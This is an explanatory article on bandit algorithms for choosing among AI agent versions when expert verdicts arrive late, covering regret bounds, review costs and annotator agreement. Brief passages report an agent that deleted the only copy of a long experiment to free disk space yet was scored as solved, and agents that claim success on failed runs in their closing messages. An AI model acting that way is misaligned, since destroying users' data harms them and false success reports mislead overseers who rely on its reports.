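# Bandit learning from late expert reviews and other delayed outcomes

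## The problem of late expert verdicts and the bandit terms it needs

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several options, sees a result only for the option picked, and wants the best total over all the picks. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look the same but pay differently. According to the historical notes in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), Thompson introduced the problem for clinical trials and Robbins later gave it its modern form. The textbook version assumes that each result arrives before the next choice, but in many real uses it arrives much later.

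Suppose a team has five versions of an AI agent, a program that carries out long computer tasks by itself. The team starts 50 runs a day for 100 days and picks one version for each run. An expert then passes or fails the run, and the verdict arrives six days after the run began. After the first six days, 50 × 6 = 300 verdicts are always outstanding. Unknown to the team, one version has a success rate 10 percentage points higher than each of the others, say 60% against 50%.

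| Term | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | One of the options; K is the number of arms | An agent version; K = 5 |
| Reward | The result of one choice, as a number from 0 to 1 | 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail |
| Horizon, T | The total number of choices | 5,000 runs |
| Gap, Δ_i | The best arm's average reward minus arm i's | 0.1 for each of the four worse versions |
| Delay, d | The number of further choices between a choice and the arrival of its result | 300 |
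| Total delay, D | The sum of all delays | 300 × 5,000 = 1.5 million |
| Outstanding results | Choices already made whose results have not arrived; σ_max is the largest number at any time | σ_max = 300 |

The first four rows are standard and follow Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). The delay terms follow *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025), which uses losses instead of rewards. Here, a loss is 1 minus the reward.

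Delay is measured in choices rather than days, so if the team doubled its pace to 100 runs a day, the same six-day wait would become a delay of 600. The delay equals the number of outstanding results here only because every verdict takes equally long. At the original 50 runs a day, a single verdict that took 60 days would have a delay of 3,000 but would add at most one to the outstanding count.

Regret is the total shortfall against always choosing the single best arm. When each arm has a fixed average, regret is the sum over arms of Δ_i times the number of times the algorithm chose arm i. A team that picked versions at random for all 100 days would expect a regret of 4,000 × 0.1 = 400 lost successes. Splitting the first 300 runs evenly, before any verdict arrives, gives an expected regret of 240 × 0.1 = 24 for those runs.

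That formula applies to the stochastic setting, in which each arm's results come from a fixed distribution. In the adversarial setting, the results may change arbitrarily over time, and regret compares the algorithm with the single arm that did best over the whole period. The task mix may drift, for example, or the experts may grow stricter in the second month, so no real adversary is needed. The distinction matters for late results because delay adds to the regret in stochastic problems but multiplies it in adversarial ones, as *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found.

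### Learning when results come at once

Every bandit algorithm has to divide its choices between exploration (trying arms to learn about them) and exploitation (using the arm that looks best so far). The crudest way is to explore first and then commit. The team could run each version 200 times, losing 80 successes in the process, and use the apparent winner for the other 4,000 runs. Slivkins shows that it is better to adapt the exploration to the results as they come in, as the usual algorithms all do.

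An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm scores each arm by adding a margin for uncertainty, √(2 ln T / n), to the arm's average reward so far, where n is the number of results from that arm. It chooses the arm with the highest score. An arm can score high because it does well or because the algorithm has hardly tried it, and either is a good reason to try it again.

Successive elimination uses the same margin to rule out arms. It plays all the remaining arms in rotation and permanently drops an arm once its average plus the margin falls below another arm's average minus the margin.

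With immediate feedback, the regret of both algorithms grows at most in proportion to ln T times the sum of 1/Δ_i over the worse arms, but the constants in this bound are loose. In the running example, 1,000 results from each version would still leave a margin of 0.13, so two averages would have to differ by 0.26 before successive elimination dropped a version. With a true gap of 0.1, it would almost certainly keep all five versions to the end. An ordinary statistical comparison would be far more likely to detect that gap from the same data, because the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about 0.02. A team of this size would want tighter margins than the textbook ones.

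Exponential weights is the standard approach to the adversarial setting. The algorithm gives each arm a weight, chooses an arm with probability proportional to its weight, and shrinks the weights of arms that incur losses. The bandit version, Exp3, receives only the chosen arm's loss. It divides that loss by the probability of having chosen the arm (a loss of 1 on an arm with probability 0.2 counts as 5) and enters zero for the other arms. These estimates equal the true losses on average. The randomness is essential because an adversary who could predict each choice could assign it a loss every time.

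Thompson sampling chooses each arm with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best arm, given the data so far. To do this, it keeps a probability distribution for each arm's success rate, draws one value from each, and plays the arm with the highest draw. With pass/fail results and no prior knowledge, an arm's distribution after s passes and f fails is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f.

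### Where the six days go

The wait for a verdict has three parts: the time the task runs, the time the finished run sits in the reviewer's queue, and the time the reviewer spends on it. The review itself can be short. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks for testing automatic judges, reports a review effort that works out at 15 minutes per item. If the agent's run takes an hour or two, nearly all of the six-day wait is time in the queue.

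This means the delay, which is constant in the example, can grow over time. At 15 minutes each, 50 runs a day need 12.5 hours of review. Two experts who each review for six hours a day get through 48, so the backlog grows by two runs a day. By day 100 it has grown by 200 runs, which adds about four days of waiting even though the experts are reviewing as fast as before.

For the algorithm, the parts of the delay also differ in what they depend on. Running time can depend on the arm, since one version may be slower than another. Review time can depend on the result, since a subtle failure may take longer to judge than a clean success. Queueing time depends on the team's earlier choices, and it is the easiest part for the team to change, because the team decides which finished run the expert sees next.

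### One verdict for a hundred steps

The median item in AgentHorizon has 121 steps, each a screenshot with a click, a text entry or some other action, and the whole item has one success label. In one 115-step recording, the logo was supposed to have a triangular accent but has a pentagon instead. The recolouring and export that follow are done as requested, so the result looks finished, and a reviewer has to find the one wrong shape.

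The reviewer also has to read the whole run to judge it, rather than stopping at the first mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. In 30.5% of the runs with such a mistake, the agent still solved the task. An outcome check can also miss harm done along the way. One agent ran out of disk space, cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment, and finished its job. The outcome check scored the run as solved.

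All that reading gives the bandit algorithm only what Rahman and colleagues call "a single bit", credited to a single arm. A failure caused at step 10 counts the same as one caused at step 110. Learning from one bit per run is slow. On day 12, when all the verdicts on the first 300 runs are in, each version has 60 verdicts, and the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 0.09, nearly as large as the gap the team is looking for. Labels on individual steps would carry more information, but mostly about where a version goes wrong, and they take the expert longer.

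### Four kinds of lateness

The simplest delays are fixed, as in the running example, or random. Random delays can return results out of order, but this does little harm if each verdict comes with its run number. Delays cause more trouble when they depend on the result. In *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) give the example of an online advertisement, where a click registers at once but the absence of a click becomes clear only after the user has left. If passes came back after three days and fails after nine, a version with a true success rate of 60% would show 82% among the verdicts received by day 12. If another version's fails came back sooner than its passes, the worse of the two versions could appear better.

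Results may also come back in batches, where a batch is a group of choices fixed before any result from that group is seen. Joulani and colleagues mention advertising systems that collect clicks and pass them on periodically; an expert panel that meets every sixth day would have the same effect. A proof in *Prudent-Banker* (2026), a paper on adversarial bandits, depends on the restriction that feedback from a group of rounds can't be used until the group ends. With 300 runs to a batch, the team has 17 batches and only 16 chances to revise its choices. Under the fixed six-day delay, the team also waits six days for the first verdicts, but then receives 50 new ones every day.

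Some verdicts never arrive, because an expert leaves or a run is too tangled for anyone to judge. If the team knows that a verdict is lost, it loses only a data point, although the estimate will be biased if successes and failures are lost at different rates. It is harder to handle a missing verdict that may still arrive. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) studies this case, called censored feedback, in which a missing result may mean either "not yet" or "never". Counting missing verdicts as failures makes a version look much worse than it is early on. After ten days the team has 500 runs and 200 verdicts, so a version that succeeds 60% of the time would appear to succeed 24% of the time. A common compromise is to wait a fixed time for each verdict. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), motivated partly by slow human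 evaluation of language models, treats any answer outside this window as missing and corrects for the share that is lost. The method assumes that this share is known in advance, but a new review team is unlikely to know it.

Finally, informative signals may arrive before the expert's verdict. An automatic test can finish minutes after the run, and a model judge can score the run the same afternoon. These are called intermediate signals, and one that a team uses in place of the final result is called a surrogate. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) models them as a state seen immediately after the choice, with the loss seen later. Whether the state helps depends on whether its relation to the loss stays stable. The signals available for agent runs are decent but not equivalent to an expert's verdict. The best automatic judge that Lù and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 with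 tools, reached 80.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) on their harder tasks.

These kinds can occur together. A single review process can have random reading times, a weekly meeting, a few lost verdicts and a test suite that returns results within an hour.

### Choosing what to label

Active learning is a related problem in which the learner chooses which items an expert should label, with the aim of training an accurate predictor from as few labels as possible. In a bandit problem, the aim is instead to give few runs to poor versions, because a better version might have completed those runs.

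The team's problem depends on what the runs are for. If they serve customers, every failure counts and regret is the right measure. If they are only tests, the team cares about picking the right version at the end, however many runs fail along the way. Slivkins calls this best-arm identification. If the 5,000 runs are already finished and the expert has time to review 500, the team has to choose the 500 that would best train an automatic judge. This is active learning, and it also involves selective feedback, which exists only for the items sent to the expert.

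A regret-minimising algorithm gives fewer and fewer runs to a version that looks poor, while an active learner keeps querying the items with the most uncertain predictions, whether or not they are good.

Late labels hurt active learners and bandit algorithms for much the same reason. An active learner that always asks about its most uncertain item may send the expert dozens of near-duplicates before a label arrives, because until then nearly the same item remains the most uncertain. Lancewicki and colleagues point out that a UCB algorithm likewise keeps choosing the arm that currently looks most promising, and up to d further choices may pass before a result corrects it.

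## Reviewing long agent runs: hours spent and agreement reached

The backlog calculation in the previous section used 15 minutes of expert time per run. In recent datasets of long computer tasks, reviewer time per run ranged from 15 minutes to more than three hours, depending on what the reviewers had to decide and how many of them looked at each run. The datasets also show how often careful reviewers disagree. Disagreement slows learning too, because a bandit algorithm then needs more verdicts to tell two versions apart.

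### Hours per run

The 15-minute figure comes from AgentHorizon and covers only the easiest of its reviews. Lù and colleagues built that benchmark from 850 screen recordings of people, not agents, doing the tasks. The company that supplied the recordings reported 6,077.5 hours of work, or 7.15 hours per recording. Writing and recording the task took 4 of those hours, and review took the other 3.15: 1.7 for a first check, 1.2 for a second, and 0.25 for the 15-minute pass. In the 15-minute pass, reviewers looked at recordings deliberately paired with the wrong instruction and confirmed all 850 pairings as failures.

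Judging a recording against its own instruction was harder. Professional annotators had made the 850 recordings while trying to complete the task, but the reviewers dropped 327 because they could not resolve their doubts about them.

A team that reviews agent runs can ignore the four hours, because the agent produces the run. The 3.15 hours are probably too high for such a team as well, because a benchmark needs cleaner labels than a bandit algorithm does, and extra review passes tripled AgentHorizon's total from the planned 1,960 hours.

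A second dataset is closer to the running example because agents did the tasks. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,128 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators independently read every screenshot, action and recorded thought in each run and explained their verdicts in writing. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers went through the run together and decided. The work took roughly 800 hours, or about 43 minutes per run, including a later recheck of the hardest runs. Because three people read each run, a single reading took at most about 14 minutes on average.

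At 50 runs a day and six hours of reviewing per expert, the team needs two experts if each run gets one 14-minute reading, six if it gets the full OSReward procedure, and 27 if it takes AgentHorizon's 3.15 hours. With fewer experts, the backlog grows without limit.

### Agreeing that a run failed

Pairs of OSReward annotators gave the same verdict on a run 83.3% of the time, and all three annotators agreed on 75% of runs. These rates are hard to judge without knowing how often the annotators would have agreed by chance. If nearly all runs fail, two annotators who mark nearly every run as a failure without looking will still agree on most of them.

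Kappa (κ) is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each gave the same proportion of passes but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice and repair their own earlier mistakes. A second annotator independently labelled 30% of the runs by three open models, and the paper reports kappas between 0.77 and 0.88 on whether a run fully completed its task. For the weakest model, the annotators agreed on 98.6% of runs. But that model rarely succeeded, and two annotators who each passed about 5% of runs at random would agree on about 90%, so kappa is (98.6 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 0.86. For another model, which succeeded more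 often, the annotators agreed on 89.2% of runs, but chance agreement was lower too, so kappa fell only to 0.77.

The same correction lowers OSReward's 83.3% to about 0.66, given that 43% of its final labels are successes. Sun and colleagues report 0.797 on a "calibrated" version of a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. The tasks probably explain part of the difference between the two datasets. OSReward's annotators deliberately included open-ended tasks that no fixed rule could check, whereas CUA-Recovery's annotators marked each item on a task's checklist as a pass or a fail. If this explanation is right, a team could make its experts' verdicts more consistent by writing the checklist before the runs start.

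### Agreeing where it failed

Annotators agree much less about which step caused a failure. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 graduate students to find the first decisive error in failed agent runs, meaning the earliest step that introduced an error that mattered to the failure and that the agent never repaired. At least two students annotated each of 294 runs, giving 310 pairs of answers. The two students named the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%.

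Only 31 of the 185 pairs that disagreed were within five steps of each other, so most of the students were pointing at different mistakes. The students knew that every run had failed, had practised on 100 runs beforehand, and had automatic summaries to help them navigate. Even with this help, a typical annotation took 30 to 40 minutes, at least twice as long as a pass/fail reading in OSReward.

Chance explains almost none of the 40.3%, because the median run has 145 steps to choose from. The comparison with the kappas above is still rough, because the people, tasks and definitions differ. The CUA-Recovery annotators also marked the step that caused each failure, but Hu and colleagues report agreement only for completion.

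The gap is still plausible, because a failure usually becomes visible at the end of a run, while the step that caused it comes earlier. In CUA-Recovery, the first visible sign of trouble appeared a median of 17 steps after the faulty step, and in 60% of cases it appeared only at the last step of the run.

One of the LongRCA runs shows how hard it can be to identify the first decisive error. A group of agents had to plan a three-day trip on a budget of $1,200. At step 73, one of them recorded nightly lodging prices as if they covered two nights. In later steps, the agents approved the budget and corrected an unrelated sum without catching the error, and the flights and lodging in the final plan came to $1,230. Anyone who knows that the prices are per night can tell from the plan that it is over budget. The official label marks step 73 as the first decisive error, but the agents didn't choose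 the property recorded at that step. At step 74, they misread the price of the one they did choose.

A team might learn faster by asking its experts to label each step of a run instead of giving the whole run a single pass or fail. Step labels carry more information per run, but a second expert would often have labeled a step differently. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assembling tasks from small parts with known answers, so that a program can label every step. A team could build its test tasks this way, but it couldn't do the same for customer requests.

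### What disagreement costs

Pass/fail verdicts are noisy enough to slow learning down. Suppose each reader gets a verdict wrong with the same probability e on every run, independently of the other readers. Two readers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this equal to OSReward's 83.3% agreement rate gives an error rate of about 9.2%.

A version with true success rate p then appears to succeed at the rate p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. In the running example, the versions with true success rates of 60% and 50% appear to succeed 58.2% and 50% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.2.

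That matters because the number of reviews needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. A standard comparison of two versions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, takes about 385 runs of each version with error-free verdicts and about 580 with these noisy ones. If the team splits its 50 daily runs evenly among five versions, each version gets ten a day, and the extra 195 runs required by the noise take almost 20 days, about three times as long as the six-day wait for verdicts.

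The team could also pay for a second opinion:

| Who gives the verdict | Wrong verdicts | Runs per version | Readings per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error-free reader | 0% | 385 | 385 |
| One reader | 9.2% | 580 | 580 |
| Two readers, plus a third if they disagree | 2.4% | 425 | 920 |

If the experts' time is the main constraint, the team does better to have them read more runs once each. If the runs are expensive or serve customers, a second reading may be worth the extra time, because the team then needs 155 fewer runs per version.

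The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that readers err independently, and some runs mislead nearly everyone. Senior reviewers for OSReward rechecked 373 candidates for a set of especially hard runs and found 18 labels that were still wrong after all the earlier rounds. Readers can agree on a wrong label, so high agreement shows only that they are consistent.

Errors that favour one version are worse. Many of the hard runs in OSReward are failures that the agent reports as successes in its closing message. Suppose one of the 50% versions often does this, and the experts pass a fifth of its failures as a result. It will then appear to succeed 50% + 10% = 60% of the time, as often as the best version, and no number of further reviews of the same kind will separate the two.

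### Longer tasks, longer reviews?

The length of tasks that agents can complete is growing quickly. The evaluation organisation METR tracks this, mostly on software tasks, using the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has grown a great deal since.

Length here means the time a skilled person would need for the task. It does not directly measure how long an agent runs, which depends on the agent as well as the task. Hu and colleagues measured an average of 37.6 minutes per run for Claude Opus 4.8 and 9.2 minutes for GPT 5.5 on the same 184 office and personal tasks. GPT 5.5 also completed more of them.

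A longer time horizon probably lengthens the wait by giving the reviewer more to check, but ten more hours of horizon do not mean ten more hours of delay. If the team doubled the length of its tasks during the 100 days of the running example, reviews would probably take longer by the end, but not necessarily twice as long, since checking work can be much quicker than doing it.

### Effort is not delay

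All the review figures above measure hours of effort, but a bandit algorithm is affected by the delay before a verdict arrives. A 14-minute reading can produce a verdict within the hour if the expert is free, or after six days if 300 runs are waiting. Effort figures therefore give a minimum delay and show how many experts are needed to keep up, but they don't give the distribution of delays that the theory requires. Estimating waiting times also requires a model of the queue that includes the rate at which runs arrive and the order in which experts review them (a later section covers such models).

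Averages also don't show how late the slowest verdicts arrive. In OSReward, a quarter of the runs had to wait for two senior reviewers to examine them together. If a team's senior experts met once a week, those verdicts could arrive days after the rest, even if each discussion took only half an hour. If the disputed runs also failed more often than the others, the delay would depend on the result, which would bias the early verdicts as described above.

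A team can measure its own delays with little effort by recording when each run started and finished, when an expert opened it, when the final verdict came in, the version and the result. The data should also include runs still awaiting a verdict, because an average over finished reviews leaves out the longest waits.

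## Choosing among agent versions when every verdict arrives late

A team that knows how long its verdicts take can estimate how many successes it will lose to the delay. If each version's success rate stays fixed, the loss happens once, near the start. In the running example it is about 24 successes, whether the team continues for 100 days or 1,000. If results may change arbitrarily over time, the best possible guarantee allows for about 1,200 lost successes over the same 5,000 runs, and this number grows with the number of runs. Both figures leave out constant factors and logarithms, which can be large.

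### One store of verdicts per version

Joulani and colleagues showed how to run an algorithm built for immediate results unchanged on late ones, as long as success rates are fixed. The team keeps a separate store of unused verdicts for each version and puts the old algorithm inside a loop:

1. The algorithm names the version it wants to try next.
2. If the store for that version holds a verdict, the algorithm takes it as the result and names another version. The team starts no new run.
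3. If the store is empty, the team runs that version, and keeps running it until one of its verdicts arrives.
4. Every verdict that arrives goes into the store for its version.

This works because, when a version's success rate is fixed, a verdict on a run from six days ago is as informative as one on a run from this morning. The method does require that how long a verdict takes is unrelated to whether it is a pass or a fail (the section on advertising conversions covers the case where they are related).

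Inside the loop there is no delay, so the algorithm loses only what it would have lost with immediate feedback. The extra loss comes from real runs whose verdicts it has not used, and a short argument limits their number. Take the last time the team ran version i. The store for that version must have been empty, because otherwise the loop would not have started a run. The algorithm had therefore used every verdict on version i that had arrived, and the only unused ones were still outstanding. Total regret is at most

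regret with immediate feedback + Σ Δ_i × (the largest number of version i's verdicts outstanding at once).

Delay adds to the regret here rather than multiplying it, because the algorithm overshoots only once per version. It may run a poor version up to 300 more times while waiting for the verdicts that will rule it out, but it stops once they arrive.

The delays can vary. If they are random, independent and average 300 choices, Joulani and colleagues' bound implies that the largest number of verdicts outstanding at once over 5,000 runs is expected to be at most about 420. This holds even if a few verdicts take extremely long.

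In the running example, each version could in principle account for all 300 outstanding verdicts at some point, so the penalty is σ_max ΣΔ_i = 300 × 0.4 = 120 lost successes. The loop can actually lose that many, because many algorithms begin by trying each version once. The first version's store stays empty for six days, so the first 300 runs all go to that version. The next 300 go to the second version, and so on. By day 30 the team has made 1,500 runs, 1,200 of them on the four worse versions.

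### Spreading the first runs

The team can avoid most of that loss by spreading its first 300 runs evenly across the versions. It then gives up only the 24 successes calculated earlier, which is 300 times the average gap of 0.08. In symbols, this is (σ_max / K) ΣΔ_i, the older penalty divided by K.

No algorithm can reliably do better. Until the first verdict arrives, the team has the same information whichever version is best. Averaged over the five versions that could be best, any way of choosing loses 0.08 successes per run during this period, so in at least one of the five cases it loses 24 or more before the first verdict. Lancewicki and colleagues proved a formal lower bound for long horizons that includes half the loss from delay, 12 in the example, plus a constant times the usual ln T / Δ_i terms for learning from noisy results.

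Whether an algorithm comes close to this bound depends on which versions it runs while it waits for verdicts. UCB stays with the version that looks best until verdicts correct it, so it can give each version up to 300 runs in a row, as in the storage loop. Lancewicki and colleagues proved that UCB can lose an amount proportional to K × d. Successive elimination rotates through the remaining versions, so it waits for verdicts on all of them at the same time. It needs about Km + d runs to collect m verdicts on every version, whereas UCB may need K(m + d). Successive elimination would therefore have 60 verdicts on every version by about day 12, and UCB, at worst, by day 36.

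They also compared UCB and successive elimination in 100 simulations of 20,000 choices each, using 20 arms with success rates between 25% and 75%. UCB did better without delay, but successive elimination overtook it at a delay of about 200 choices. Both algorithms used a margin of √(2/n), which is narrower than the textbook one. Even with that margin, detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 800 verdicts per version, so in the running example successive elimination would probably rotate through all five versions until about day 86. Most of the gaps between the simulated arms were larger than 0.1.

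Lancewicki and colleagues' guarantee for successive elimination grows with the largest gap, while the lower bound grows with the average gap. The difference is small in the example (30 against 24) but can be large if one version is much worse than the best. With one gap of 0.4 and three of 0.02, the largest gap gives 120 lost successes and the average gives about 28.

Schlisselberg and colleagues closed this gap by making elimination stricter. Their algorithm drops a version only when its results are worse by several margins, so it drops versions roughly from worst to best. The order matters because a version's share of the outstanding runs depends on how many versions are still in rotation. With 300 runs outstanding, a terrible version accounts for about 60 of them if it is dropped while all five versions are running, but 150 if it is one of the last two.

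A few extremely slow verdicts do little harm when success rates are fixed. Lancewicki and colleagues bounded the regret from delay using a quantile of the delay, such as the median, rather than the average. If half of all verdicts arrive within 300 choices and the other half never arrive, the learning part of the bound doubles and the delay part stays at about 300 times a gap in success rate, or less. Rotating among versions becomes wasteful if the missing verdicts are mostly the best version's, because the algorithm keeps running the other versions while it waits. For this case, they proposed pausing each version once it has enough verdicts for the current round of comparisons. Pausing lowered the regret in a simulation where only 10% of the best arm's results came back.

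The constants in these bounds are as loose as those for immediate feedback. In Joulani and colleagues' bound for UCB with delay, the learning part alone is about 2,700 lost successes in the running example, while choosing at random would lose 400.

### When results may change over time

The storage method fails if the best version can change, because an old verdict may then be irrelevant to a new run. For this adversarial setting, Joulani and colleagues ran several copies of an ordinary algorithm, each of which waits for the verdict on one choice before making the next. With 300 verdicts outstanding, the team needs 301 copies, and each learns from only about 17 runs. The regret guarantee grows from √(KT) ≈ 158 to √(301 × KT) ≈ 2,740, which is why they described the effect of delay as multiplicative.

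A single copy of exponential weights does better. In the version analysed by György and Joulani (2020), in *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, the algorithm adds up the estimated losses that have arrived for each arm, L_i, and chooses arm i with probability proportional to exp(−ηL_i). The step size η controls how far one verdict moves the probabilities:

η = √( ln K / (tK + outstanding results, summed over the first t choices) )

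The team can calculate this at every choice without knowing how long any verdict will take, because it only has to count the pending verdicts.

The proof compares the algorithm with an imaginary one that already has every outstanding verdict, and even the verdict on the run it is about to start. The imaginary algorithm's regret is at most ln K / η. The real algorithm's probabilities lag behind, and the lag costs at most η × (K + outstanding results) on each run. Adding up over all runs gives

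ln K / η + η (KT + D).

A larger step size shrinks the first part but increases the second. The best step size gives a total proportional to √(ln K (KT + D)), and György and Joulani proved a bound of three times this. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the bound is at most √(KT) + √D, or about 158 + 1,225 in the running example.

The number of arms, K, multiplies T in this formula but not D. It multiplies T because the algorithm sees only the chosen arm's loss and must divide it by the probability of choosing that arm, which makes the estimates noisy when the probability is small. An outstanding verdict adds at most η to the regret on average, however many arms there are, because the probability of choosing an arm cancels the division by that probability. In *A Unified Analysis of Nonstochastic Delayed Feedback for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits, Linear Bandits, and MDPs*, Zierahn, van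 der Hoeven and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of limited feedback and delay in the same way for a wider class of problems, including ones where each choice combines several arms.

Protection against arbitrary change makes the algorithm learn slowly. With 300 verdicts outstanding, the step size is √(305/5) ≈ 7.8 times smaller than with immediate verdicts. Suppose the success rates are actually fixed, at 60% and 50%, and every loss estimate equals its average value. On day 100 the algorithm gives the best version about 29% of the runs, compared with 20% for random choice and 93% for the same algorithm with immediate verdicts. Over the whole period it loses roughly 375 successes, only slightly fewer than the 400 lost by choosing at random.

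The √D term in the regret is unavoidable if results can change arbitrarily. Suppose the versions that do well are redrawn at random every 300 runs and stay fixed in between. The team makes all 300 choices in a block before it sees any of that block's verdicts, and verdicts from earlier blocks are useless, so it can only guess. Over 5,000 runs there are about 17 blocks, and by luck one version will come out ahead in more of them than the others, typically by around √17 ≈ 4 blocks' worth of runs. The team's regret is measured against that version, so it is around 300 × √(5,000/300), which is again about 1,225. The known lower bound for a fixed delay, which Zierahn and colleagues restate, is √(KT) + √(dT ln K) up to constants. *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) matches it with a more complicated relative of exponential weights.

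A similar penalty appears when the options form a continuum, such as every possible setting of an agent's time limit. Liu, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays*, assumed that nearby settings perform similarly and proved a regret bound in which delay adds about √D, up to logarithmic factors, for both fixed and changing rewards. For fixed rewards, their algorithm tests a coarse grid, discards the poor regions and refines the rest. It does not need to know D, but their algorithm for changing rewards must be given it.

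### Skipping the slowest verdicts

The total delay D can be a misleading measure. György and Joulani give the example of a single result that stays missing until the end while all the others arrive immediately. D is then about T, the number of rounds, even though only one result was late.

The remedy is to stop waiting for very late results and treat each as if it had arrived with a loss of zero, which may lose up to one success per skipped run. If the algorithm skips a set of runs S, the delay penalty changes from √D, where D is the total delay, to |S| + √(D without S). Suppose experts return verdicts on 4,900 runs after 20 choices each, but 100 tangled runs early in the project each wait for 3,000 choices (60 days). The total delay is 398,000, and its square root is about 631. Skipping those 100 runs reduces the penalty to 100 + √98,000 ≈ 413.

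The early form of this method required the team to know each run's delay when starting the run. Zimmert and Seldin removed the requirement, and György and Joulani applied their rule to exponential weights. The algorithm skips a run once it has been outstanding for more than √(D_t / ln K) choices, where D_t is the sum of the outstanding counts so far, excluding runs already skipped. By the end of the running example this threshold is about 950 choices, or 19 days, so the rule keeps the six-day verdicts. In the first days the threshold is much lower, and the rule would discard some ordinary verdicts. The guarantee still holds, but a team with only a few hundred verdicts is unlikely to want to discard any.

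Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin (2022) proved in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* that no algorithm can improve on skipping by more than a constant factor. They extended the argument with the 300-run blocks to uneven delays. Each block contains the choices the learner must make before the block's first result arrives, so longer delays make longer blocks. The longest blocks correspond to the skipped runs, and the remaining blocks give the square-root term.

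### One algorithm for both settings

A team usually cannot tell in advance whether its success rates will stay fixed. A "best of both worlds" algorithm has near-optimal guarantees in both the stochastic and the adversarial setting. Masoudian and colleagues obtained such guarantees by retuning Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, but they had to assume that it is given the longest delay in advance. Their 2024 follow-up handled extreme delays better. Schlisselberg and colleagues then took a different approach, which starts by assuming that success rates are fixed and keeps checking that assumption.

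The algorithm starts with all versions active and equally likely to be chosen. Whenever verdicts arrive, it updates each version's average loss. It then removes from the active group any version whose average loss, minus nine margins, is still above an upper estimate of the best version's loss.

A removed version still gets some runs so that the algorithm can find out if its results improve. Its probability of being chosen starts at no less than half an equal share, which is 10% with five versions. The algorithm collects enough verdicts to check whether the version is still as bad as it looked at removal. If it is, the algorithm halves the probability and doubles the length of the next check. If the version does much better than expected, the algorithm doubles the probability (up to the starting value) and halves the length of the next check.

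Late verdicts complicate these checks, because a verdict may arrive after the probability has changed. The algorithm stores such verdicts under the probability used when the run started, and uses them if it returns to that probability. This resembles the storage loop of Joulani and colleagues, except that each verdict is also labeled with a probability.

Three kinds of evidence make the algorithm give up on fixed success rates:

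- An active version's average loss, recalculated with each loss divided by the probability of the choice, falls well outside the range that earlier verdicts allowed.
- The total loss so far is higher than fixed success rates could plausibly produce.
- A removed version does unexpectedly well in 3 ln T separate checks, which is 26 in the running example.

After any of these, the algorithm switches to an adversarial method such as Zimmert and Seldin's for the remaining runs.

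The gain over the earlier algorithms is largest when success rates stay fixed. The table shows the part of each guarantee that comes from delay in that case, leaving out constants.

| Guarantee | Delay part, fixed success rates | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Joulani and colleagues | σ_max ΣΔ_i | 120 |
| Lancewicki and colleagues, fixed delay | d × largest gap | 30 |
| Masoudian and colleagues | Σ σ_max / (Δ_i ln K) + d_max K^(1/3) ln K | about 8,300 |
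| Their 2024 follow-up | Σ σ_max / (Δ_i ln K) + min(d_max K^(2/3), √(D K^(2/3))) | about 8,300 |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues | (σ_max / K) ΣΔ_i | 24 |

Here d_max is the longest delay. A team that ran a worse version every time would lose only 500 successes, so a guarantee of losing at most 8,300 is useless in this case. The bound divides by the gap, so it is largest when the versions are nearly equal and a wrong choice matters least. In the adversarial setting, Schlisselberg and colleagues' guarantee is √(KT ln T) + √D. The extra ln T factor raises the first term from 158 to about 460. The 2024 guarantee doesn't have this factor, but it adds other terms that come to about 2,400 in the example.

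The proof relies on thresholds that no review team could use as they stand. With 1,000 verdicts on each version, nine textbook margins come to 1.17, which is more than the whole range of the loss, so the algorithm would never remove a version and would choose at random for all 100 days. The test on total loss has a threshold of at least 272 √(KT ln T), about 125,000 in the example, and 5,000 runs cannot produce a loss that large. With five versions, the loss could not reach the threshold before about 5.8 million runs, which would take more than 300 years at 50 runs a day. A team could lower the thresholds and keep the design, but it would have to test the algorithm by simulation because the proof would no longer cover it.

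### When the expert compares two runs

Experts sometimes find it easier to say which of two runs is better than to pass or fail each one. Bandit problems with this kind of feedback are called dueling bandits. Wang and colleagues studied them with late answers, and assumed that the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference between two hidden quality scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

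In the simpler of the two models, a score is a weighted sum of features, such as which base model and which tools a version uses. The model passes this sum through a curve, which makes it a generalised linear model. The other model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network.

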